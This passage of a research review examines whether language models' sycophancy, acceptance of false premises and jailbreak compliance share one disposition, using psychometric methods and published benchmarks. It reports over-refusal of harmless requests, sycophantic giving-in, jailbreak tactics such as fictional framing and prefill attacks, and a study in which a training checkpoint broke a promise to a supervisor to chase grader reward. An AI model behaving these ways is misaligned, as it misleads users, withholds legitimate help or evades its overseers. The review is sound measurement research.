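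To tell these explanations apart, researchers could encourage objections until *F* reaches 5%. If the models were reluctant to object, *H* should rise to about 81%. If they had missed the errors, *H* should rise only to about 52%, because the extra objections would be guesses.

### What a single disposition predicts

The rate at which a model fails to resist when it should is 1 − *H*, which equals Φ(*c* − *d′*/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Failures therefore depend on both the threshold *c* and the sensitivity *d′*. Suppose two models have a threshold of 0.5 on all three tests, but one has a *d′* of 1 on every test and the other a *d′* of 3. The first fails 50% of the time and the second 16%. Across many such models, the three failure rates would correlate strongly because the models differ in general ability, even though they are all equally compliant.

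A single compliance disposition therefore requires thresholds to correlate across the three tests. Models that need strong grounds to contradict a user should also need strong grounds to challenge a premise or refuse a request. A correlation between error rates alone would not be enough to show a single disposition. Even correlated thresholds could come from separate mechanisms that the same training produced.

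A weak correlation would be harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues estimated models' thresholds on their own test of when to act and compared them with thresholds on four other tests. Across 18 models, the correlation was near zero for three of the four tests and +0.51 for the last, where it depended on three models. But when they trained four models to act more readily on their own test, thresholds moved in the same direction on all six outside tests they tried. So thresholds can share an influence that a comparison between models doesn't reveal. These tests mostly concern tools and plans rather than users, but the same could be true of compliance.

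The threshold also reflects any habit of saying "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their question, asking whether using a tool was a mistake instead of whether it was wise. In four of 16 models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". A yes/no test of sycophantic agreement has the same problem if resisting always means answering "no". The test needs both true and false claims, and some questions worded so that agreeing with the user means answering "no".

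### Checking what the model knows

A failure is weak evidence of compliance if the model doesn't know the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often on questions they had got wrong without pressure. Without a knowledge check, weaker models will tend to look more sycophantic.

Vennemeyer and colleagues' filter requires the model to clearly prefer the right answer under a neutral prompt and to give it in at least 80% of repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter because a model may prefer the right answer and still often give another one. The equivalent for false premises is to ask the model directly about both the false and the true premises. For jailbreaks, it is to make each request without the disguise and keep only the harmful requests that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it fulfils.

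After filtering, Vennemeyer and colleagues' unmodified model accepted almost every true claim and almost no false ones. That is good behaviour, but the threshold is hard to estimate from rates near 0% and 100%. Researchers need to add pressure until the model sometimes gives in, while keeping the questions within its knowledge.

Some tests take their true claims from questions that the model first answered wrongly. The user objects, and the test records whether the model switches to the right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this switch progressive sycophancy, and calls abandoning a right answer regressive sycophancy. It is useful to report the two separately, but they aren't a balanced pair, because the model can answer the questions used to test regressive sycophancy but not those used to test progressive sycophancy.

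### Matching the prompts and grading the pressure

The two halves of a test should differ only in whether the model ought to resist. Wagner shows a problem with SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A program that used only which words a question contained could separate the two kinds with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore do well on SelfAware by reacting to vocabulary. The same method scored 0.59 on CREPE, where all the questions come from one forum.

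Closely matched pairs of requests reduce this problem. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then made small edits to produce harmful counterparts. One pair is about killing a Python process (a running program) and killing a person. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a stricter review, in which both requests had to keep the same topic and a similar form. Reviewers judged each request as written rather than guessing the user's intentions, and could mark it as uncertain. They chose the pairs without looking at any model's results.

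Matching the wording does not guarantee that the pairs are equally difficult. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated their analysis on smaller sets of matched requests, the absolute values changed, so every model in a comparison should get the same items.

The wording of the user's objection needs the same care. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark in which a user objects either before or after the model answers. SycEval reported that early objections cause more sycophancy, but at its two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objections named a specific answer. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both objections named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of five comparisons.

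The position of the instruction about answer format also mattered. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving in by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another, on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but that would not easily explain opposite effects. A detail like this could change the ranking of models and hide or create a correlation between tests.

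SycEval applies four levels of pressure. The user first simply objects, then adds a claim of expertise, then an invented justification, and finally a fake citation. Using several levels helps avoid rates near 0% or 100% and shows whether *H* and *F* change together as the theory predicts. But a citation also looks like evidence, so giving way to it may be reasonable. *Pander Score* (2026) reduces this problem by using topics on which users are unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks.

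A more extreme view does not always exert more pressure. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for positions at various distances from their own. The models moved 30–50% of the way towards nearby positions but only 7–24% towards distant ones. This pattern did not hold for factual questions, so each kind of test needs its own scale of pressure. Wang and Koch also measured the effect of reminding a model of its earlier answer without giving it an argument.

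Researchers can also vary the strength of the reasons to resist. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests at five levels of harm. A model's threshold should then be the level at which it starts to refuse.

### Scoring the answers

Many answers combine resisting and going along. A model may refuse and then answer anyway, or write the caption and add a correction underneath. Röttger and colleagues counted such answers as partial refusals. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of harmless requests and partially refused another 21.6%, so *F* is about 60% if partial refusals count as refusals and 38% if they don't. With *H* unchanged, counting them as refusals would lower *d′* by 0.55 and *c* by 0.27. This change in *c* is larger than the difference Gupta and Tanwisuth's study found between prompts that encourage answering and prompts that encourage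 refusal.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as resisting. They grouped requests for clarification, which made up about a third of all responses in their wider experiment, with compliance. This makes the models look more compliant than if asking about a suspicious request counted as resisting. An automated judge assigned the categories, and a human who checked 105 responses agreed with it on only 69%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that offered safe help. The changes in *c* between prompts are probably more reliable than its absolute level.

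Simpler scoring methods have their own errors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automated judges with a search for typical refusal phrases. The search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. Some apparent refusals come from a separate filter run by the provider, so they are not evidence about a disposition inside the model. On one set of harmless requests, this filter accounted for about three quarters of Opus 5's refusals.

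If two tests share a scoring method, its errors can make their results correlate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that two of them, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, formed a separate group, which the researchers interpreted as a distinct trait concerning harm in context. These were also the only two benchmarks scored by searching for phrases, so the shared scoring method may partly explain the grouping.

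### Test sets that already have both halves

Several existing test sets have prompts of both kinds. For false premises, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) puts each of 25 facts into five false framings and adds 20 questions with true premises. Reusing the facts lets researchers compare framings without changing what the model needs to know.

| Test set | Prompts to resist | Prompts to go along with | Main gaps |
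|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 harmful requests | 250 harmless look-alikes | No disguised requests, and too easy for many current models |
| OR-Bench | 600 harmful requests | 80,000 harmless look-alikes, including about 1,000 hard ones | No matched pairs, and selection favours requests that models refuse |
| CREPE | Forum questions with false premises | Sound questions from the same forum | No matched pairs or built-in knowledge check |
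| *RPCBench* | 400 requests with faulty premises | The same requests without the fault | Covers only recommendations |
| *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* | 125 prompts built from 25 false claims | 20 questions with true premises | Few true premises, and the tested model got them all right |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | False user claims about sums and simple facts | True user claims about the same subjects | Little variation once the model passes the knowledge check |
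| Buchan | The false side of 12 factual topics | The true side of the same topics | Few factual topics, and the other 13 topics are opinions |

Other sets cover only one side. The collection in *Knowing but Not Correcting* was manually reviewed to ensure that every premise contained a false claim, so measuring *F* would require adding a matching set of true premises.

The sets of harmful requests are the largest, but they are poor tests of jailbreaks. XSTest's requests are single, undisguised questions, and Röttger and colleagues included the harmful ones mainly to check that a model wasn't complying with everything. Current models have little room to improve on the harmless requests, as those tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused only 0.4–2.8% of them.

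Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built a harder test by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three models then voted on whether each result was safe. *OR-Bench* estimates that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 accepted requests, or about 1,440, could still be harmful. Its hard subset was chosen from requests that several leading models had refused. Since models refuse harmful requests more readily, this subset could contain a higher share of mislabelled requests, and some apparent over-refusals would then be correct refusals. The selection also disadvantages the models used to make it.

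Cui and colleagues also told the language model doing the rewriting not to use fictional framing, since it kept turning crimes into film scenes. Jailbreaks are often disguised as fiction, so OR-Bench cannot show whether a model refuses them because they are harmful or because it refuses crime stories in general. A balanced jailbreak test would put harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, as in the two crime-novel scenes about keys.

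## Do the failures rise and fall together across models?

If a single compliance disposition causes all three failures, a model that often fails one test should also often fail the others. Of two large studies that looked for patterns like this, one found a single factor behind almost everything it measured, while the other found that refusing harmful requests was nearly unrelated to telling the truth. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured behaviour.

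### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers use it to see whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could produce the correlations between the columns. The simplest version has one factor *F*:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>*F* + *u*<sub>i</sub>

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is a model's score on test *i*, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. The loading λ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the test reflects the factor, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is everything specific to that test, including noise. If the *u*<sub>i</sub> terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a correlation of 0.48.

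Nobody observes *F*, so its scale is arbitrary, and researchers set its variance to 1. They also need enough correlations to work out the loadings. Three tests give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the first loading follows directly:

λ<sub>1</sub>² = *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>13</sub> / *r*<sub>23</sub>

A model with a single shared cause fits most sets of three positive correlations perfectly, so a researcher with only one score for each of the three failures can't test whether they share a cause. With four tests, there are six correlations and only four loadings (the strength of each test's link to the shared cause) to estimate, which leaves two correlations to check the model against.

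With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. Researchers choose one set using a rule called a rotation, which usually favours factors that each involve only a few tests. The reported correlation between two factors depends partly on this choice.

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. It has no separate term for variation specific to each test, so it summarises the correlations without testing whether one factor is enough to explain them.

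### Estimating a trait from single prompts

Item response theory works with individual prompts instead of total scores. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's latent trait, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates models above and below that difficulty. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, models with a θ of 0, 1 and 2 pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, they pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time.

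These probabilities stay the same if we add 1 to every θ and every *b*, or if we double every θ and every *b* and halve every *a*. Assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models removes this ambiguity.

In a small sample, a prompt may also happen to divide the models perfectly, in which case the fit keeps improving as *a* grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added mild assumptions about which values are plausible. They tested the change by fitting the statistical model separately to two halves of their sample. The prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The 25 that discriminated most in one half kept 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other half without these assumptions and 76% with them.

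A high θ on harmful requests alone still mixes sensitivity with threshold.

### A model with general and specific factors

To test for a compliance disposition, researchers could extend the item response model to cover all three failures. For prompt *j* from test *t*, the probability of going along with the user would be:

*P* = σ(*g*<sub>j</sub>*G* + *s*<sub>j</sub>*S*<sub>t</sub> + *k*<sub>j</sub>*R* − *d*<sub>j</sub>)

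*G* is the general factor, which affects all three failures, and each *S*<sub>t</sub> is a specific factor that affects only one. The loadings *g*<sub>j</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> give the strength of these factors on each prompt, and *d*<sub>j</sub> reflects how hard it is to get models to go along with it. *R* is a model's tendency to answer "yes". Its sign *k*<sub>j</sub> is +1 where going along means answering "yes", −1 where it means answering "no", and 0 where the prompt calls for neither. Measured toward "yes", the effect of *R* is the same on every yes/no prompt, so it acts as an intercept for each model.

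Different parts of the data identify each term:

- Correlations between tests of different failures identify *G*, assuming that the specific factors are unrelated to it and to one another.
- Any extra correlation between prompts testing the same failure identifies *S*<sub>t</sub>, so each failure needs several prompts.
- Prompts on which "yes" and "no" swap roles identify *R*. Without them, *R* and *G* always push in the same direction, and a researcher can't separate them.

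The analysis needs another term for ability, which makes a model more likely to go along with sound prompts and less likely to go along with faulty ones. If the test includes only faulty prompts, it can't distinguish a capable model from one that resists going along with prompts in general.

If a single disposition accounts for the failures, *G* should be large and the specific factors small. Any positive correlation among the three failures will produce some *G*, so its size relative to the specific factors matters more than whether it exists.

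### The case for one factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to attack and acceptance of human oversight. In one sycophancy scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions WeWork and Uber, then claims experience at a well-known start-up programme. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

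The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation, and the second only 7.8%. Every behaviour except self-preservation (−0.11) loaded positively on the first component, which Petrova and Burden compare to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

Several of the 37 behaviours are similar to jailbreak resistance, though none has that name. "Robustness" covers adversarial attacks in general. "Boundary erosion" includes a conversation that begins with password advice and ends with a request for ways to get into someone else's account. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

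The paper shows the correlation between sycophancy and robustness only as a colour in a chart, but the loadings limit what it can be. A loading is a behaviour's correlation with the first component. If two behaviours have loadings λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, the correlation between them must lie within √((1 − λ<sub>1</sub>²)(1 − λ<sub>2</sub>²)) of λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. The table applies this bound to sycophancy, which has a loading of 0.885.

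| Behaviour | Loading | Product with sycophancy's loading | Possible correlation with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary erosion | 0.904 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Harmful system prompts | 0.872 | 0.77 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | 0.800 | 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Harmful content | 0.663 | 0.59 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| Prefill attacks | 0.493 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |

In this sample, models that resisted sycophancy also tended to resist attacks, and the correlation was at least moderate for robustness and boundary erosion. The correlation was weaker for harmful content, perhaps partly because models averaged 4.65 out of 5 on it, which left little room for variation. The study has no separate measure of false-premise acceptance.

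### The case for several factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting traits of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation but fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of mismatch that should be below about 0.06) of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three-factor version passed one standard test of fit, but no version had an RMSEA below 0.06.

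The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.01 with truthfulness and at 0.65 with contextual harm. The researchers are confident only that there are at least two factors. An analysis of individual prompts supported this, with a large improvement from one factor to two and a smaller one from two to three.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 across models. Both scores correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on the hard part of OR-Bench, where a model does well by answering harmless requests.

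Differences in threshold would produce this pattern. If models differed mainly in sensitivity, meaning how well they recognised harm, the better ones would have done well on both kinds of request. The formula for separating a trait from a response bias, (1 + ρ)/2, gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation between models comes from threshold. With ρ between 0.67 and 0.77, threshold accounts for about 85% and sensitivity for the rest. This estimate assumes that the two vary independently, and it may overstate threshold's share because some of OR-Bench's hard requests may really be harmful.

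So there is good evidence for a general readiness to comply or refuse across requests for help. The evidence that this readiness doesn't extend to truthfulness is weaker than a correlation of 0.01 suggests, because the truthfulness factor isn't a clean measure of telling the truth. It combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether they refuse risky requests.

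The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether models still refuse a request when its style changes, so it is probably the closest of the eight benchmarks to a jailbreak test. AHB and TruthfulQA scores correlated at −0.56, so models that refused more tended to be less truthful.

### Why the two studies disagree

Petrova and Burden studied more behaviours than models, and estimated 666 correlations from 24 models. Even if those models were independent, a correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.77. A second factor would also be hard to detect, because the first component in random data of the same size can explain up to about 14% of the variation. A real second factor that explained a tenth of the variation could therefore look like noise.

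Several of their statistics also repeat the same information. If 37 behaviours have an average correlation of 0.54, the first component must capture at least 55% of the variation. That average also gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, the value they report, and even an average correlation of 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90. This overlap doesn't cast doubt on the general pattern, but the statistics don't rule out further factors beneath it.

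Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 28 correlations across 134 models, so they could estimate each correlation more precisely and test how well a single factor fits. But five of their eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, so their factors reflect the choice of benchmarks as much as the models.

#### The judges

Petrova and Burden used one judge for every behaviour, so the behaviours could correlate only because something about a model's writing style raised its score each time (a halo effect). To check for this, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the conversations. These two models' scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.77 and 0.72, and all three judges scored Claude models higher than other models by similar margins. Human ratings of 50 conversations correlated with the main judge's at 0.84.

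These checks make favouritism towards Claude models unlikely, but all the judges could still reward the same style. Little direct evidence exists on how large that effect would be. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited language models that graded student essays and found no convincing evidence that they showed a stronger halo effect than trained human raters.

In the other study, each benchmark had its own scoring method. This avoids a scoring bias shared across benchmarks, but each method's errors weaken the correlations between them. TruthfulQA used a program that compares the wording of answers. When the researchers ran the same models again, a typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer questions.

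#### The missing reversed tests

A single compliance disposition should make a model worse at resisting users who are wrong and better at going along with users who are right. Petrova and Burden's list of behaviours doesn't include answering harmless requests like those in OR-Bench. The closest behaviour they test is "corrigibility", which means accepting valid corrections. If their general factor were simply resistance to users, corrigibility should load negatively on it, but it loads at +0.47.

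Petrova and Burden's factor therefore seems to be mostly about how well models judge a situation, such as whether a request is good or bad, whereas refusal strictness is mostly about how readily they refuse. This suggests that the two studies found different things, but the evidence is modest because corrigibility scores were all close to the maximum.

#### TruthfulQA as a substitute for sycophancy

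TruthfulQA's questions invite popular falsehoods, but the user normally states no opinion for the model to agree with. A model could repeat a myth it learned as fact and still correct a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The lack of a link between refusal and truthfulness is therefore weak evidence about sycophantic agreement.

Even tests that are all labeled sycophancy may not measure the same thing. According to *PARROT* (2025), the four tests in Syco-bench, which include taking the user's side in a dispute and accepting delusions, correlate at less than 0.3 across models. That counts against a strong general disposition, unless the individual tests are too noisy to correlate well with anything.

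### How much of the correlation is capability?

More capable models may do better on every test without being less compliant. Petrova and Burden compared models' scores on their general factor with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks. For the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the general factor. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9.

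*BrokenMath* (2025) found a similar pattern when models were asked to prove theorems that had been altered to make them false. Every model accepted false statements much more often when it couldn't solve the original problem. Models also accepted some false statements when they could solve the original, so capability isn't the whole explanation.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two behaviours would be related among equally capable models. If *r*<sub>xy</sub> is the correlation between the behaviours, and *r*<sub>xc</sub> and *r*<sub>yc</sub> are their correlations with capability, it is:

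*r*<sub>xy·c</sub> = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xc</sub>*r*<sub>yc</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xc</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yc</sub>²))

If two behaviours correlate at 0.54, the average in the study, and each correlates at 0.6 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.54 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.28. If each correlated at 0.72 with capability, it would be only 0.04. The correlation with capability is uncertain, and a small difference in it can determine whether much of the relationship remains or very little.

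Sycophancy and robustness both load on the general factor above the average of about 0.74, so controlling for capability would probably weaken their relationship less. If capability affects them only through the general factor and their correlation is 0.71, the product of their loadings, controlling for capability would reduce it to about 0.54. This estimate is also only illustrative, because the paper doesn't report how either behaviour correlates with capability.

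Capability doesn't explain the refusal strictness factor well. More capable models should be better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other.

### How much of it is developer effort?

Developers who work hard on one kind of safety usually work on others too. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours.

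In the study's published scores, about 85% of the variation in overall scores is between developers, and 15% is between models from the same developer. If the models had been sorted at random into groups of the same sizes, about 35% of the variation would have been between groups. This suggests that the correlations depend heavily on differences between nine developers, even though the study has 24 models.

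Some of these differences are hard to explain by capability. Mistral Large 3 scored below Mistral Small 3.2, and GPT-5 Mini scored above Gemini 3.0 Pro. The ranking of developers also depends on the measure. Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores, but OpenAI's scored higher on robustness, at 4.43 compared with 3.92. That could reflect separate training projects with different priorities.

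Researchers could reduce the problem by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores and correlating what remains. This requires many models from each developer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 36 Alibaba models, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google, so their data would be a good starting point. Neither paper reports this analysis.

If a developer's training creates a real compliance disposition, controlling for developer as well as capability would hide part of it, because doing so subtracts the developer's average. Both the adjusted and unadjusted correlations are worth reporting, and explaining the difference between them requires experiments on individual models.

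### The structure of sycophancy as people see it

Another approach is to study which behaviours *people* see as belonging together. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 participants across three studies to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The final questionnaire has eight items and three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement.

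The three factors correlated at 0.27–0.62 in one study and 0.44–0.58 in the next. A general factor accounted for 70% of the variation in total scores in the first study and 61% in the second, but a one-factor model fitted significantly worse than a three-factor model. People therefore seem to recognise sycophancy as a whole while distinguishing agreement from flattery.

Two of the items for uncritical agreement are reverse-scored: whether the chatbot disagreed with the user's points and whether it questioned the user's assumptions. The difference between them is close to the difference between sycophantic agreement and false-premise acceptance. Ratings on the two items were more strongly correlated than their shared factor predicted. Rehani and colleagues attribute this to the items' similar meaning, though it could also come from both being reverse-scored.

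The general factor may come largely from how the researchers made the conversations. Half came from a chatbot told to agree and flatter, and half from one told to challenge the user. This difference alone would make agreement and flattery correlate. In the second study, ratings of uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.22 among conversations with the *same* kind of chatbot. In the third study, the corresponding correlations were 0.49 and about 0.27.

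The instructions bundled several behaviours together, as a developer's training might, so they raise much the same problem as developer effort. The scale measures how people perceive conversations, and it can't show whether models that flatter more also give in to jailbreaks more.

### Has anyone tested all three failures together?

No published study seems to have tested all three failures with balanced prompts across a large set of models. A few come close.

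*H-Neurons* (2025) combines tests of false-premise acceptance, sycophancy and jailbreaks in one set, which also includes prompts with false background information. It describes the first three failures as over-compliance. However, each score counts only cases where the model goes along when it should resist, so a model that objected to everything would score very well.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tests similar behaviours with 350 prompts, including false assumptions, claims of authority and unethical proposals. It covers eight versions of Gemini, too few for a factor analysis. A single judge scored each response for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. Higher sycophancy went with lower truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40, but a poor overall impression of a response could have worsened both scores. This risk is greater than in Petrova and Burden's study, which used separate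 conversations for each behaviour.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 24 traits, including sycophancy and harmful compliance, in altered versions of three models. In its factor analysis, sycophancy grouped with narcissism and an appetite for risk. The researchers excluded harmful compliance from that analysis because they considered it a safety behaviour rather than a personality trait, so the analysis can't show whether it goes together with sycophancy.

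The best-balanced set is the questionnaire that Contreras (2026) wrote for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. It has 240 statements about how assistants behave, about half of them reversed. They cover expressing agreement with users despite disagreeing, correcting misunderstandings behind a request, and refusing. Each of the 25 models rated every statement 30 times.

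The analysis produced five factors, including deference and guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse). Guardedness correlated with the other factors at no more than 0.09 in either direction. Yet when Contreras averaged the items for each factor into a score, deference and guardedness correlated at −0.64, so models that described themselves as more deferential tended to describe themselves as less guarded. A compliance disposition would predict this. The gap between the two figures is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.01 correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness, which comes from the same kind of rotation.

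The models' descriptions of themselves were poor predictors of their behavior. Across the five factors, the average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings of the models' responses was only 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though people and automated judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Every model also rated itself below 2 out of 5 on deference, so the correlation of −0.64 is based on small differences between low scores.

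A behavioural version would need several balanced tests of each failure, a knowledge check, scoring methods that differ between tests, and more models than most of these studies used. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and models from the same developer provide less evidence than independent ones.

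## What happens when a model is made more agreeable

Differences between developers complicate comparisons across models. Comparing versions of one model that differ in character avoids this problem. If a single compliance disposition causes all three failures, a more agreeable version should more often agree with mistaken users, accept false premises and comply with harmful requests.

### Pleasing the user or pleasing the grader

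Preference training is the most obvious source of a general tendency to please users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophantic answers in five leading assistants and attributed them to raters' preference for agreeable answers. Training on such preferences would produce a general tendency if the model learned one rule that scores well nearly everywhere, such as "satisfy the user".

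Another rule that scores well is "satisfy the grader", meaning whatever scores the answers in training. Researchers call this reward-seeking. The two rules lead to the same behaviour as long as graders reward agreement, but they differ on harmful requests, because developers reward refusals. A model that follows the first rule should be inclined to help with these requests, while a reward-seeking model should refuse unless a disguise makes the request look like something graders reward. Reward-seeking could therefore make a model both sycophantic and firm about refusing.

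Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The model can't be using the grader's preference as a guide to what users want, because the two conflict in both sets of documents.

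They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. How the model weighed users against the leadership and the law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

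So training can increase deference to a grader without a matching increase in deference to users. But this run is a poor guide to training on human preferences, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders in coding tasks but rely on a rough sense of what satisfies users in ordinary chat. They didn't test for sycophancy, false-premise acceptance or jailbreaks. They did train one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users and another to please graders, and testing both for these failures would be a useful next step. The user-pleasing version would need more work first, since it still sided slightly with the grader on three of four coding evaluations.

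### Playing an agreeable character

An easier way to change a model's character is to assign it a role. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Half the statements were reversed, which limits the bias toward agreeing that distorts many questionnaire scores. The model then replied in character to 4,950 opinions, each followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?" A program scored the replies by keyword, giving 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

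| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and agreement | Agreement score as default assistant | Average score in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
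| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Nine of the 13 correlations are positive and statistically significant, though three of those nine are 0.42 or lower. Even the largest correlation, in Llama, reflects a modest change in behaviour, since a character one standard deviation more agreeable scored only about 0.07 higher. The paper's introduction gives an effect size of 2.33 for SmolLM3, but the results table gives 0.46 for that model and no more than 1.28 for any other.

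In all nine models with a significant positive correlation, the average character agreed less than the default assistant. A straight line fitted to Llama's results would put even the most agreeable possible character at about 0.24, below the default score of 0.36. So the agreeableness that the questionnaire measures doesn't seem to be what makes the default assistant agree with people.

The correlation may mainly reflect models' ability to play a character. The descriptions cover personality and communication style, and a model that plays an accommodating mediator well will agree with people. The prompts also concern opinions rather than false claims, so a character may agree simply because it shares the opinion.

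Harmful requests seem to follow a different pattern. Shah and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2025), who found that villainous characters increased harmful outputs by 62%. Villains are rarely agreeable, so a single compliance disposition would predict fewer harmful outputs. However, the increase may come from playing the part and have little to do with going along with the user.

Other traits affect accuracy too. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told models to answer in line with descriptions such as "extremely careless". Descriptions of low conscientiousness lowered three large models' scores on safety tests by 20–40 percentage points and reduced their general knowledge scores. Descriptions of high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points. Low conscientiousness also worsened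 results on a sycophancy test, in which the user disputes the model's answer. A careless character might abandon an answer because it doesn't care much about being right, not because it wants to please.

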